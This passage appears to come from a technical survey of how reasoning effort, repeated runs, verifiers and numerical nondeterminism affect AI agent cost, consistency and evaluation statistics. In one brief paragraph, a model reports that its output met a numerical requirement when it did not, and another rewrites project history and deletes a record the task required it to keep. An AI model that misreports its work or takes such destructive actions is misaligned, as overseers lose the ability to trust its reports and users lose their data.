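| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.2 | 67.9 | 2.9 | 40 / 29 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 59.9 | 56.1 | 1.0 | 18 / 36 |

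Five models gained between 2.7 and 5.7 points, although Claude Sonnet 5.5's gain could easily be due to chance. Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 3.7 points, mostly on tasks that reward initiative. In one such task, a supplier announces a price rise for Monday, and a colleague on leave has an approved order that somebody should place before then. Nobody asks the agent to look for this. On these tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 52% to 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89, so it read less of the shared workspace and missed the problem.

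Higher effort also made all six models worse at conflict tasks, in which a teammate presses for a split of resources that is worse for the team. Across the six, 46 results got worse and 20 got better. The models noticed more about their teammates and gave in to them more often. This decline would not show in an overall score, because the same models improved by an average of 8.4 points at taking the initiative.

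### One long run or several short ones

More runs can be a better use of the same money when each attempt is independent and the developer can tell which one worked. If a run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, a budget of $C$ buys $C/c$ runs, and the chance that all of them fail is

$$(1-p)^{C/c} = e^{-Cs}, \qquad s = \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}.$$

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) shows that the best plan is to repeat the method with the highest $s$ when the budget is large enough.

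Suppose a low-effort run costs $1 and a high-effort run costs $3. On a fairly easy task, low effort succeeds 50% of the time and high effort 70%, so $s$ is 0.69 for low effort and 0.40 for high effort. For the same $3, three low-effort runs have an 87.5% chance of at least one success, compared with 70% for one high-effort run. On a harder task, low effort succeeds 10% of the time and high effort 50%. Three low-effort runs then have only a 27% chance of at least one success, so one high-effort run is the better choice.

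Dong and Shigida compared three ways to use a budget of $2 per problem on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest website: one long run of SWE-agent, three independent runs with a third of the budget each, and repeated single calls to the model with no tools. For every model they tried, the single calls solved the most problems for the money. The agent's costs grew almost with the square of the number of calls because each call added to the context. Some runs also kept adjusting an approach that could not work.

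Contest problems are self-contained, so a model can solve one in a single response. It can't change a flight that way, because it has to look up the booking first. For agents that need tools, the more useful finding is that beyond some spending limit per run, another dollar helped more in a new run than in the old one. But *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) found that search agents often stopped early with tool calls left, so extending a single run may help in web search.

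The formula also assumes that a developer knows $p$ for each task. An average over many tasks is a poor substitute, because repeated runs don't help with a task the agent can never solve. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort is an extreme case. Its runs on DeepSWE were very cheap, but in four runs per task it solved only 5 of the 113 tasks. Most of the other tasks needed more effort or a better model rather than more attempts.

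Models are not good at predicting how much effort a task needs. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* tested having each model pick an effort level after reading the task description, and found no consistent advantage over assigning levels at random. Starting at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only after a failure worked better. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% compared with always using the highest effort, and cut the cost by 17.4%.

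That method can't score lower than the highest effort in this kind of calculation, which counts a task as solved if either recorded run solved it. The more informative comparison is cost, which fell for four of the eight models on Terminal-Bench and rose for the other four. The calculation also uses the benchmark's own grader to decide when to retry, and few developers have a check that reliable.

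### Recognizing a good run

Suppose a developer keeps running an agent until a checker accepts the result. The checker accepts a correct result with probability $a$ and an incorrect one with probability $b$. However many runs the developer pays for, the share of accepted results that are correct is

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

With $p = 0.6$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.2$, 88% of accepted results are correct. If the checker accepts 60% of incorrect results instead of 20%, this share falls to 70%. More runs raise the chance of getting an accepted result, but only a better agent or a better checker makes that result more likely to be correct.

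Software tests can be good checkers, because they run the code and don't depend on the agent's account of it. An agent's own checks are weaker. On one Terminal-Bench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the grader found that it did not. On another, GLM-5.2 did more checking at its highest effort than at its lowest, but it also rewrote a project's history and deleted a record that the task required it to keep. Each model passed the same task at lower effort.

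Using another model to check the runs helps less than one might hope. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the chance of at least one correct run kept rising as agents made more attempts, but the agents could not reliably pick the correct one. Neither could GPT-5, which sometimes rejected a correct run even when it had only one to judge. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined 36 Terminal-Bench tasks on which an agent had succeeded in some of its five runs and failed in others. The median gap between a model's scores for the successful and failed runs was only 0.049, and in 14 tasks the gap was below 0.02. With gaps that small, a little noise can give a failed run the highest score.

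*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a verifier chooses better among long runs when it uses a finer scale, scores each run several times and judges separate criteria. For the airline, the criteria might be whether the agent read the cabin class, whether the rules allowed the change, and whether the customer agreed to the correct terms. Each of these is easier to check than whether the whole conversation went well.

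A majority vote needs no checker, but it requires answers that a program can compare. It also strengthens whatever tendency the agent already has. If the agent always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, a vote among three runs raises an accuracy of 60% to about 65% but lowers an accuracy of 40% to about 35%. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another, which is more likely when the agent has to name an obscure film than when it has to decide whether to approve a refund.

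### Undoing a bad run

A developer can throw away a failed patch if each run works on its own copy of the code, but refunds and emails take effect at once. If the first run refunds the wrong order and a second run refunds the right one, the company has paid twice. A later run also can't unsend an email that contains another customer's details.

Most benchmarks ignore this difference. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. In the logs of their tests, they found agents booking flights with the wrong card. A second attempt might fix the score, but somebody would still have to reverse the first charge.

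Repeated runs are still possible before the first irreversible call. A harness can give several runs access only to the tools that read records, have each propose a change, and then execute one proposal. For a request that arrives by email with all the details, this requires little beyond the extra tokens. It works less well in a live conversation, because a customer won't answer the same questions for each run, and later answers may depend on what the agent said earlier. Extra reasoning before the booking change may be the only way to use more compute there.

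### A worked budget

The DeepSWE results in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* give realistic costs for work that a developer can test and redo. Every plan in the table allows one retry after a failure and assumes that the check for failure is always correct. The costs are averages per task, including retries. "High" here means the xhigh setting.

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then high | High, then high |
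|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

If a company had 1,000 similar bugs and $4,000 to spend, using Sol with two low-effort attempts would fix about 596 bugs for $1,688. Making the retry high-effort would fix another 172, at about $12 each, and bring the total to $3,796. Using high effort for both attempts would fix 31 more, at about $73 each, but the total would rise to $6,044. With that approach, $4,000 would cover only 662 of the bugs and fix about 529, fewer than two low-effort attempts would fix across all 1,000.

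The choice of model matters even more. Two high-effort attempts with Luna fix 706 bugs for $425, while two low-effort attempts with Sol fix fewer bugs and cost four times as much. Sol's low-then-high plan fixes 62 more bugs than Luna for an extra $3,371, or about $54 per additional fix. Luna is the better choice for a company that values a fix at less than that. Running Luna first and passing only its failures to Sol might be cheaper, but we can't tell from these averages how many of Luna's 294 failures Sol could fix.

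If a person is waiting for the result, their time may cost more than the tokens. The same researchers valued waiting time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and found that it made up more than 80% of the total cost for Terra on Terminal-Bench. This estimate assumes that the person does nothing else while waiting, which is rarely true. Still, the cost of waiting can justify starting two runs at once instead of starting the second only after the first fails.

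The calculation changes when the agent gets only one attempt. In an invented example, the airline pays $0.15 per conversation at low effort, with an 80% success rate, and $0.45 at high effort, with an 83% success rate. The extra reasoning costs $0.30 per conversation and prevents three failures in every hundred, so each prevented failure costs $10. If a wrong booking takes $60 of staff time and compensation to fix, high effort is clearly worth the extra money. Under Dong and Shigida's rule, the airline would choose low effort, because $s$ is 10.7 at low effort and 3.9 at high effort, but that rule assumes the airline can try again.

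## Why identical runs differ and what reasoning changes

Running an agent a second time on the same task is useful only because the result may differ from the first. For an agent that changes live bookings, the same variation is a fault, because two customers with identical requests can get different answers. Reasoning can both reduce and increase this variation. Once an agent has written down a conclusion, its next action usually follows from it, but the reasoning also adds hundreds of tokens in which two runs can reach different conclusions.

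### From rounding errors to different words

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At 1, the software uses the model's own probabilities, and at 0 it takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same output.

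In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, the numbers BF16 can represent are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1.0 one at a time, each is less than half a step, so the total rounds back to 1.0 both times.

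The order of addition depends on how the software divides the work among processors. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. An agent's output can therefore depend on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

These errors matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a differently configured system, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two answers therefore continued with different words, and the model generated the rest of each from a different context. Such flips are common. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du and Khan (2026) switched six models between two 16-bit formats on the same hardware, which changed between 49% and 100% of the outputs.

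A reasoning trace adds tokens, which makes a near-tie more likely to occur. If each token had a 0.1% chance of flipping, two runs would differ about 4% of the time in a 40-token tool call and about 63% of the time in a 1,000-token trace. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens often have especially close probabilities in reasoning models.

They tested this by running four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On the AIME 2024 exam, the accuracy of a 7B reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 combinations, compared with 1.71 for a similar-sized model without reasoning. The exam has only 30 problems, though, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviations were close, at 1.04 and 0.83 points, even though the reasoning model's answers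 varied far more in length, which suggests that traces can differ a great deal and still lead to the same answer.

Using 32-bit arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation, and *Stochastic CHAOS* describes specialized software that produces identical outputs whatever the batch size. Both help with debugging because a developer can replay a failure exactly, but neither makes the agent more reliable. If the agent fails on a request, it will fail every time that request is repeated, and a customer who words the request slightly differently may still get a different result. Rabanser and colleagues found that most models handled faulty tools well but that many were sensitive to paraphrased instructions.

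### From different words to different results

The clearest evidence of how much these differences affect the final score comes from software-repair experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, so an improvement of two or three points between single runs could be luck.

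The spread in scores understates how often individual results change, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. DeepSWE-preview's scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across ten runs on the same 500 tasks, in the harness it was trained with. If the tasks vary independently, the variance of a run's score is the average of $p(1-p)$ divided by the number of tasks, where $p$ is the chance of success on a task. The average of $p(1-p)$ is then about $500 \times 0.015^2$, or 0.11. Two runs disagree on a task with probability $2p(1-p)$, so they should disagree on roughly 22% of the tasks, or about 110. This estimate is rough because ten runs don't measure a standard deviation very precisely.

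When the temperature was set to 0, the spread between runs stayed the same or grew for every combination of model and harness. DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other, while Devstral-2's scores barely changed. Developers who lower the temperature to make an agent more predictable may therefore reduce its success rate without making it more consistent.

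The lower temperature delayed the point where runs diverged. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median position of the first differing token rose from 5 to 56. Even at temperature 0, runs diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. When a model reasons before its first tool call, a difference that early is usually in the reasoning.

Bjarnason and colleagues trace one such case. Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, had to add a method to Django, a Python web framework, so that programmers could loop over the pages of its `Paginator` class. Two runs wrote the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then assumed the location of `django/core/paginator.py` and searched only that file, while the second searched the whole `django/core/` directory. The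 first run put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and it failed. The second looked at more of the code, found the right place and succeeded.

The wording at token 94 may not have caused the failure, although Bjarnason and colleagues more or less blame it. The narrow search still found the right file. The fatal mistake came later, when the agent chose where to insert the method, and by then the two runs differed in many other ways. To show that the wording mattered, an experimenter would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates. The case shows only how a tiny numerical difference can lead to different tool calls.

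### How a thought narrows the next action

Once an agent has written a thought, its next action becomes much more predictable. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the next action with Llama-3.1-8B on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. Entropy is 0 when one action is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more actions. It averaged 1.23 when the agent acted without thoughts and 0.30 when it wrote a ReAct-style thought first. If they used natural logarithms, this is like going from 3.4 equally likely actions to 1.35.

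In one task, the agent has to heat an apple and put it in a garbage can, and it has just opened the microwave. If it acts without first writing a thought, it will probably heat the apple, but it may put something down or walk away. A thought makes the action it supports more likely, even when the thought is mistaken and the action is wrong.

Predictable actions are therefore not necessarily good ones. The Llama agent's actions had low entropy when it used thoughts, but it succeeded on only 29.1% of the tasks, compared with 21.6% without thoughts. In another of Kim and colleagues' cases, an agent looking for a bar of soap finds only a soap bottle in a cabinet and puts it back. In its next thought, it decides to return to the same cabinet, and it gets stuck in a loop. When the Llama agent was instead prompted to reflect on its current state in relation to the goal, and given a matching worked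 example, its success rate rose to 60.5%.

The entropy figures also leave out part of the variation. Kim and colleagues measured how much the action varies after a particular thought, but a second run would usually write a different thought. If $A$ is the next action and $T$ the thought, the total is

$$H(A) = H(A\mid T) + I(A;T).$$

Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the action before the agent starts to reason, and $H(A\mid T)$ is what remains once it has written its thought. The mutual information, $I(A;T)$, is the part that comes from different thoughts leading to different actions. The 0.30 is an estimate of $H(A\mid T)$. Subtracting it from 1.23 doesn't give $I(A;T)$, because 1.23 is for an agent that writes no thoughts, and $H(A)$ for the agent that writes them is unknown.

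In an invented example from the airline, the agent has just read a basic economy booking and can either decline the flight change or make it. Without reasoning, it declines 80% of the time. With reasoning, it declines 99% of the time when its trace mentions the rule on basic economy and 1% of the time when its trace omits the rule.

| Agent | Traces that mention the rule | Agent declines | $H(A\mid T)$ | $I(A;T)$ | $H(A)$ |
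|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | – | 80.0% | – | – | 0.50 |
| Reasoning, rule often overlooked | 80% | 79.4% | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Reasoning, rule rarely overlooked | 98% | 97.0% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

In the middle row, each trace almost completely determines the action, but customers get different answers as often as they did without reasoning because the traces differ between runs. Reasoning makes the agent more consistent only in the last row, because nearly all of its traces reach the same conclusion.

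A developer can estimate the total variation by stopping the agent just before an important decision and sampling its reasoning and next action many times. This works even when the provider hides the trace. If the trace is visible and the software can resume from it, the developer can also hold one trace fixed and resample only the action. Actions that vary after a fixed trace suggest that the reasoning ends without determining which action to take. If actions vary only between traces, the reasoning is raising different considerations each time, and a prompt that names the rule to check is more likely to help.

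### Comparisons over repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each of GAIA's 165 tasks and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier review had found errors in them. Those errors also weaken results that depend on a few tasks from the full set of 50, such as those for the think tool. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than the others, but the gains in reliability were smaller than those in accuracy.

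That finding is weaker evidence about repeated runs than it seems, because the overall reliability score combines consistency with robustness to changed conditions and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. A model can therefore score higher without behaving more consistently across runs. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions but in a different order.

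Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 where they could, but reasoning models don't let users choose it, so they ran at their providers' defaults. This may have made the reasoning models look less consistent than they would have at the same temperature as the others. Judging by the software-repair results, the effect on success or failure could be small. The models also differ in age and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

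*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning methods on a single model, GPT-4.1 Nano, running each method 30 times. The tests covered six kinds of task, including arithmetic puzzles, programming and sonnet writing. The paper measures run noise by standardizing the scores on each benchmark and then taking the variance between runs, so lower is better.

| Method | Average score | Run noise |
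|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.134 | 3.91 |
| Chain of thought | 0.279 | 2.71 |
| Majority vote over several chains of thought | 0.227 | 8.11 |
| ReAct | 0.304 | 4.11 |

Chain-of-thought prompting doubled the average score and reduced the noise by 31%. ReAct scored slightly higher but was about as noisy as answering directly. The noise figure for majority voting is odd, because combining several chains should smooth out their differences. Either the noise measure or the implementation of majority voting may be unreliable, so the 31% reduction is also somewhat doubtful.

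Potatmitis and colleagues also tried to find out why identical runs differ. Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the variation, and neither did clearer prompts, although those raised average performance. In ten runs each of three newer models, more reasoning effort used more tokens but didn't reliably raise average performance or reduce variance. For methods that search through several partial solutions, replacing the model's judgement of each one with a perfect check made the results more consistent. Most of these tasks involve no tools, and Potatmitis and colleagues warn that tool-using agents may vary in other ways.

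Chain-of-thought prompting can raise a model's average score while making it less likely to answer a question correctly every time. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, 25 times each, without tools. Telling the models to think step by step raised the average score of all five that had no built-in reasoning, though GPT-4o-mini's gain could be due to chance. The share of questions answered correctly all 25 times rose by 10.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't change significantly for GPT-4o, and fell for the other three, including a 17.2% drop for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also fell by 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the reasoning models.

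Meincke and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps with hard questions but introduces occasional mistakes on easy ones. Even a small loss on easy questions can make consistently correct answers less likely while average accuracy rises. For example, if reasoning raises the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 60% on a hard question and lowers it from 100% to 97% on an easy one, the average over the two rises from 60% to 78.5%. But the chance of answering the easy question correctly 25 times in a row falls from 100% to 47%, and the chance of doing so on the hard question stays close to zero.

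The closest comparison for agents that use tools is a security test in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Two runs of the same task agreed 90% to 99% of the time without thinking and 65% to 94% of the time with it. This fits the middle row of the airline example, where the traces themselves end in different conclusions.

Reasoning makes runs agree more when it takes an agent from succeeding most of the time to succeeding nearly always. It makes them agree less when an agent that always failed starts to succeed occasionally, or one that always succeeded starts to fail occasionally. These results therefore don't support a general claim that reasoning makes runs agree.

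### Consistency in current models

A stronger model can improve consistency far more than the average score suggests. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents search logs and other records to find the causes of 90 failures in online services. They ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol three times at medium reasoning effort. Depending on the harness, Luna had mixed results on 32% to 36% of the cases, solving them in some runs but not in others, compared with 7% to 8% for Sol. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher for Sol, so most of its advantage came from reliably solving cases that Luna solved only sometimes.

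With the coding agent Codex as its harness, Luna solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the cases in the three runs. If each case varied independently, the standard deviation would be less than 4 points, so one would expect a narrower range. Something may have affected whole runs at once, or the spread may be due to chance.

Raising reasoning effort had a much smaller effect than changing the model. It added 2 to 4 points to the success rate, made the agents search more widely, and made runs take 1.5 to 4 times as long. Bi and colleagues compared effort settings using one run each, so they couldn't tell whether higher effort made repeated runs agree more often.

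An agent can also be consistent even if it passes few tasks on every attempt. In *ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild 18 computer circuits that they could test but not inspect. They had two attempts at each circuit, with up to six hours per attempt and the highest available reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra passed 27.8% of the tasks both times, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 33.3%. Combined with the total number of passes, these figures show how many tasks each agent passed twice, once or never.

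| Agent and information given | Passed both times | Passed once | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, no description of the circuit | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with a description | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no description | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with a description | 6 | 2 | 10 |

In every row, 16 of the 18 tasks had the same result both times. Most failures were on tasks that the agent failed both times, so the cause was probably a lack of ability rather than bad luck. One wrong output in the hidden tests fails the whole circuit. Partial scores varied more, with the two attempts differing on average by about 15 to 16 percentage points without a description of the circuit and by 7 to 11 points with one. However, the description increased the difference for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which almost never passed.

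### Which differences matter

Two runs can differ in many ways that no customer would notice. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) tried to separate harmless differences from harmful ones by running six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. Across the 1,140 runs, the agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (average similarity 0.87 out of 1). The arguments they passed to those tools varied more (0.69), and their final messages were almost never identical.

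When a model's sequence of tools was highly consistent on a task, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was less consistent. The consistency of the arguments passed to the tools had no significant relationship with success. Yagubyan concludes that, even without knowing the right answer, a developer can monitor the tool sequence and ignore variation in the arguments.

The first half of that advice is reasonable, but the study doesn't show that unusual sequences cause failures. It compares different combinations of model and task, so a vague or difficult task could lower both consistency and success. The agents were less consistent on vague requests, such as "Get me ready for the investor call".

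The grader checked only selected arguments, often loosely, so it accepted differently worded emails and search queries. In customer service, an agent can fail solely because it used the wrong order number or flight, so only variation in free text is safe to ignore.

Yagubyan also recommends watching the first two tool calls, because 60% of the differences in tool sequence began there. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so the first two made up most of the run. None of the six models was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, which is one, completed only seven of the tasks, with similarities of 0.89 for tools and 0.58 for arguments, close to GPT-4o's 0.87 and 0.57.

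In longer runs, the important differences seem to appear at a different stage. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) used existing trajectories from Toolathlon, a benchmark whose tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls. The data include three runs by each of 22 models on 108 tasks. Lee focused on 515 combinations of model and task where some runs succeeded and others failed. Comparing runs within each combination holds both the model and the difficulty constant.

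For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's score was the number of tools it shared with this list, divided by the number that appeared in either the run or the list. Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task. The gap was undetectable halfway through the run, barely detectable at three quarters, and clear only by the end. A call to a tool outside the list raised by 22.7 percentage points the probability that the next call would also be outside it.

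Lee describes this as a gradual drift in which each departure makes the next more likely, eventually causing the run to fail. The results would look much the same if the run went wrong first and the departures followed. An agent whose edit has gone wrong may call unusual tools to find out why, often several times in a row, and one that gives up early will never reach the tools that successful runs use at the end. Random sampling makes the runs differ, but the choice of tools may not be the difference that determines whether a run succeeds.

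Lee's data give a reason not to read too much into the Django case. Among runs of the same task by the same model, those that began with a less common tool succeeded about as often as the rest (51.3%). The text of two runs usually diverges within the first few dozen tokens, but a different first step often has little effect on whether a run succeeds.

Lee proposes restarting runs that stray from the usual path. When runs are three quarters complete, a monitor would compare their tools with the list and restart the lowest-scoring third. Lee estimates that this would raise the success rate of the restarted runs from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody restarted an agent to test it. The estimate assumes that each new run keeps as close to the usual path as successful runs do, which a restart can't guarantee.

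If we assume more simply that a new run does as well as the average run in Lee's sample, where about 49.4% succeeded, the gain would be only about 4.5 points. The estimate also covers only combinations where some runs succeeded and others failed. In Toolathlon as a whole, 65% of the combinations failed in all three runs, and restarting those would mostly add cost.

Of the runs the rule restarts, 44.9% would have succeeded if left alone. The rule also suits only work that a developer can undo. An airline agent, for example, might already have changed a booking before the restart.

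## Testing whether reasoning helped

The effect of reasoning varies so much between models and tasks that a developer usually has to measure it on their own agent. The basic method is to take two versions of the agent that differ only in their reasoning, run each several times on the same tasks, and compare the results task by task. The difficult parts are collecting enough runs and keeping everything else the same.

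### Holding everything else fixed

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of such a comparison. The benchmark has 258 tasks in simulated phone apps, where a user sends photos or screenshots and the agent must act on them. Every model used the same harness, system prompt, 511 tools and simulated user, with a limit of 100 steps. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 at three reasoning settings.

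| Reasoning | Tasks solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 29.1% | 27.8 |
| Medium | 36.1% | 27.6 |
| High | 41.5% | 36.1 |

The step limit matters because the agent took more steps at high effort. A limit of 30 would have cut off many of those runs and might have erased the benefit of reasoning. A developer should test with the limit the agent will have in practice and record how often each version reaches it.

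Changing the harness can have a much larger effect than reasoning. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2 fixed 63.5% of the bugs in one harness and 34.9% in another. The first allowed 500 tool calls per run and the second 100, though they differed in other ways too. A developer who turns on reasoning while moving to a new harness will therefore learn little about the effect of reasoning.

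The grader also has to treat both versions alike. A language model graded Ma and colleagues' runs. On a sample of 100, it passed 34, while the majority of three human experts passed 44. It accepted 73% of the runs that the experts passed and 4% of those they failed. If a grader accepts the same share $a$ of correct runs and $b$ of incorrect runs from both versions, the measured difference is $a-b$ times the true one. Here that factor is 0.69, so the measured gain of 12.4 points from high effort would correspond to a true gain of about 18. These shares could differ between versions if, for example, one writes more persuasive messages, so the developer should hide the reasoning trace and the version's name from the grader.

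A program that compares text can also reject correct answers because of their format. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested whether agents can track their progress on a task by requiring a tag at the end of each reply. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% because it wrapped every reply in JSON, which the strict grader rejected. With the wrapper removed, 99.6% of its tags before its first action were correct. If reasoning changed how often a model used such a wrapper, its score from this grader would change even if its ability did not.

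Conditions can also change during an experiment. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5, a quota ran out after 8 of the 114 tasks, and a different model took over as the simulated customer. They reported only the other 106. Alternating between the two versions, instead of finishing one before starting the other, makes an interruption like this affect both about equally.

### How many runs to make

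Suppose a developer runs each version $n$ times on the whole benchmark, and each version's score varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. The difference between two such averages has variance $2\sigma^2/n$, so its standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

The developer counts a difference as real if it is more than $z_{\alpha/2}$ standard errors from zero. At the usual 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. To pass 80% of the time, the true difference $\delta$ has to be another $z_\beta = 0.84$ standard errors larger:

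$$\delta = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Bjarnason and colleagues use this formula with $\sigma = 1.5$ points, the median in their software-repair experiments. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the runs needed. With 500 tasks and two versions, that means 9,000 and 36,000 attempts. Detecting a 5-point difference takes only 2 runs per version.

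The last figure is too optimistic for most developers, because the formula assumes that they know $\sigma$. If they have to estimate it from two runs of each version, the difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. Even with ten runs, a measured value of 1.5 is compatible with a true value from about 1.0 to 2.7, so the number of runs needed could be from 5 to 30 instead of 9. Ma and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 at high effort, but they used only three runs, so the true value could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 7.6.

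The value of 1.5 also applies only to a benchmark of about 500 tasks. It corresponds to an average $p(1-p)$ of about 0.11. If $v$ is this average, a benchmark of $N$ tasks has $\sigma = \sqrt{v/N}$, which gives 3.4 points on 100 tasks and 4.7 on the 50 tasks of τ-bench's airline domain. Detecting a 2-point difference would then take 45 runs per version on the 100 tasks and 89 on the 50. Both come to roughly 4,500 attempts per version, so using a smaller benchmark doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to detect a small effect.

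For a typical in-house test, suppose there are 100 tasks with a $v$ of 0.15 for both versions. With $m$ runs per task, the 95% margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.15}{100\,m}},$$

which is 10.7 points with one run per task and 4.8 with five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference with five runs, the true difference has to be about 6.9 points.

When there is only one run per task, a developer can use McNemar's test, which Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend. Like the earlier paired test on the five software incidents, it counts only the tasks on which the versions differ. Suppose the version with reasoning solves 18 tasks that the other fails, and fails 8 that the other solves. The test statistic is

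$$\frac{(|18-8|-1)^2}{18+8} \approx 3.1,$$

which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A 10-point gain on 100 tasks can therefore be due to chance.

The procedure is also worth testing on a case where the right answer is no difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. An agent developer can do this by splitting the runs of one version in half and comparing the halves as if they came from different versions. If these comparisons often give a significant result, either the margins are too narrow or something changed during the experiment.

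Testing many settings produces false alarms even when the procedure is sound. If a developer compares four effort settings with a baseline and none has any effect, the chance that at least one comparison looks significant is up to about 19%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, corrected a public leaderboard for multiple comparisons and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Deciding in advance which comparison matters most avoids much of this problem.

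A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that reasoning makes no difference. If the measured gain is 1 point with a margin of error of 4.8 points, the true effect could be anything from a 3.8-point loss to a 5.8-point gain. To conclude that reasoning makes no practical difference, a developer has to decide beforehand how large a gain or loss they would ignore, then collect enough runs for the whole interval to fall within that range.

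### These tasks or others like them

The margins so far apply only to the tasks in the test. An airline wants to know how well an agent will serve next month's customers, whose requests will be different. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on a wider population of similar questions. It shows that their uncertainties must be calculated differently.

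Reasoning may help with some requests and hurt with others, so a different sample of 100 tasks would give a different average effect even if the developer measured each one perfectly. If the true effect varies between tasks with standard deviation $s$, the variance of the measured difference is

$$\frac{s^2}{N} + \frac{2v}{Nm}.$$

More runs reduce only the second term. Here are the margins for the 100 tasks above with an invented $s$ of 20 percentage points.

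| Runs per task | Margin for these 100 tasks | Margin for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.7 points | 11.4 points |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
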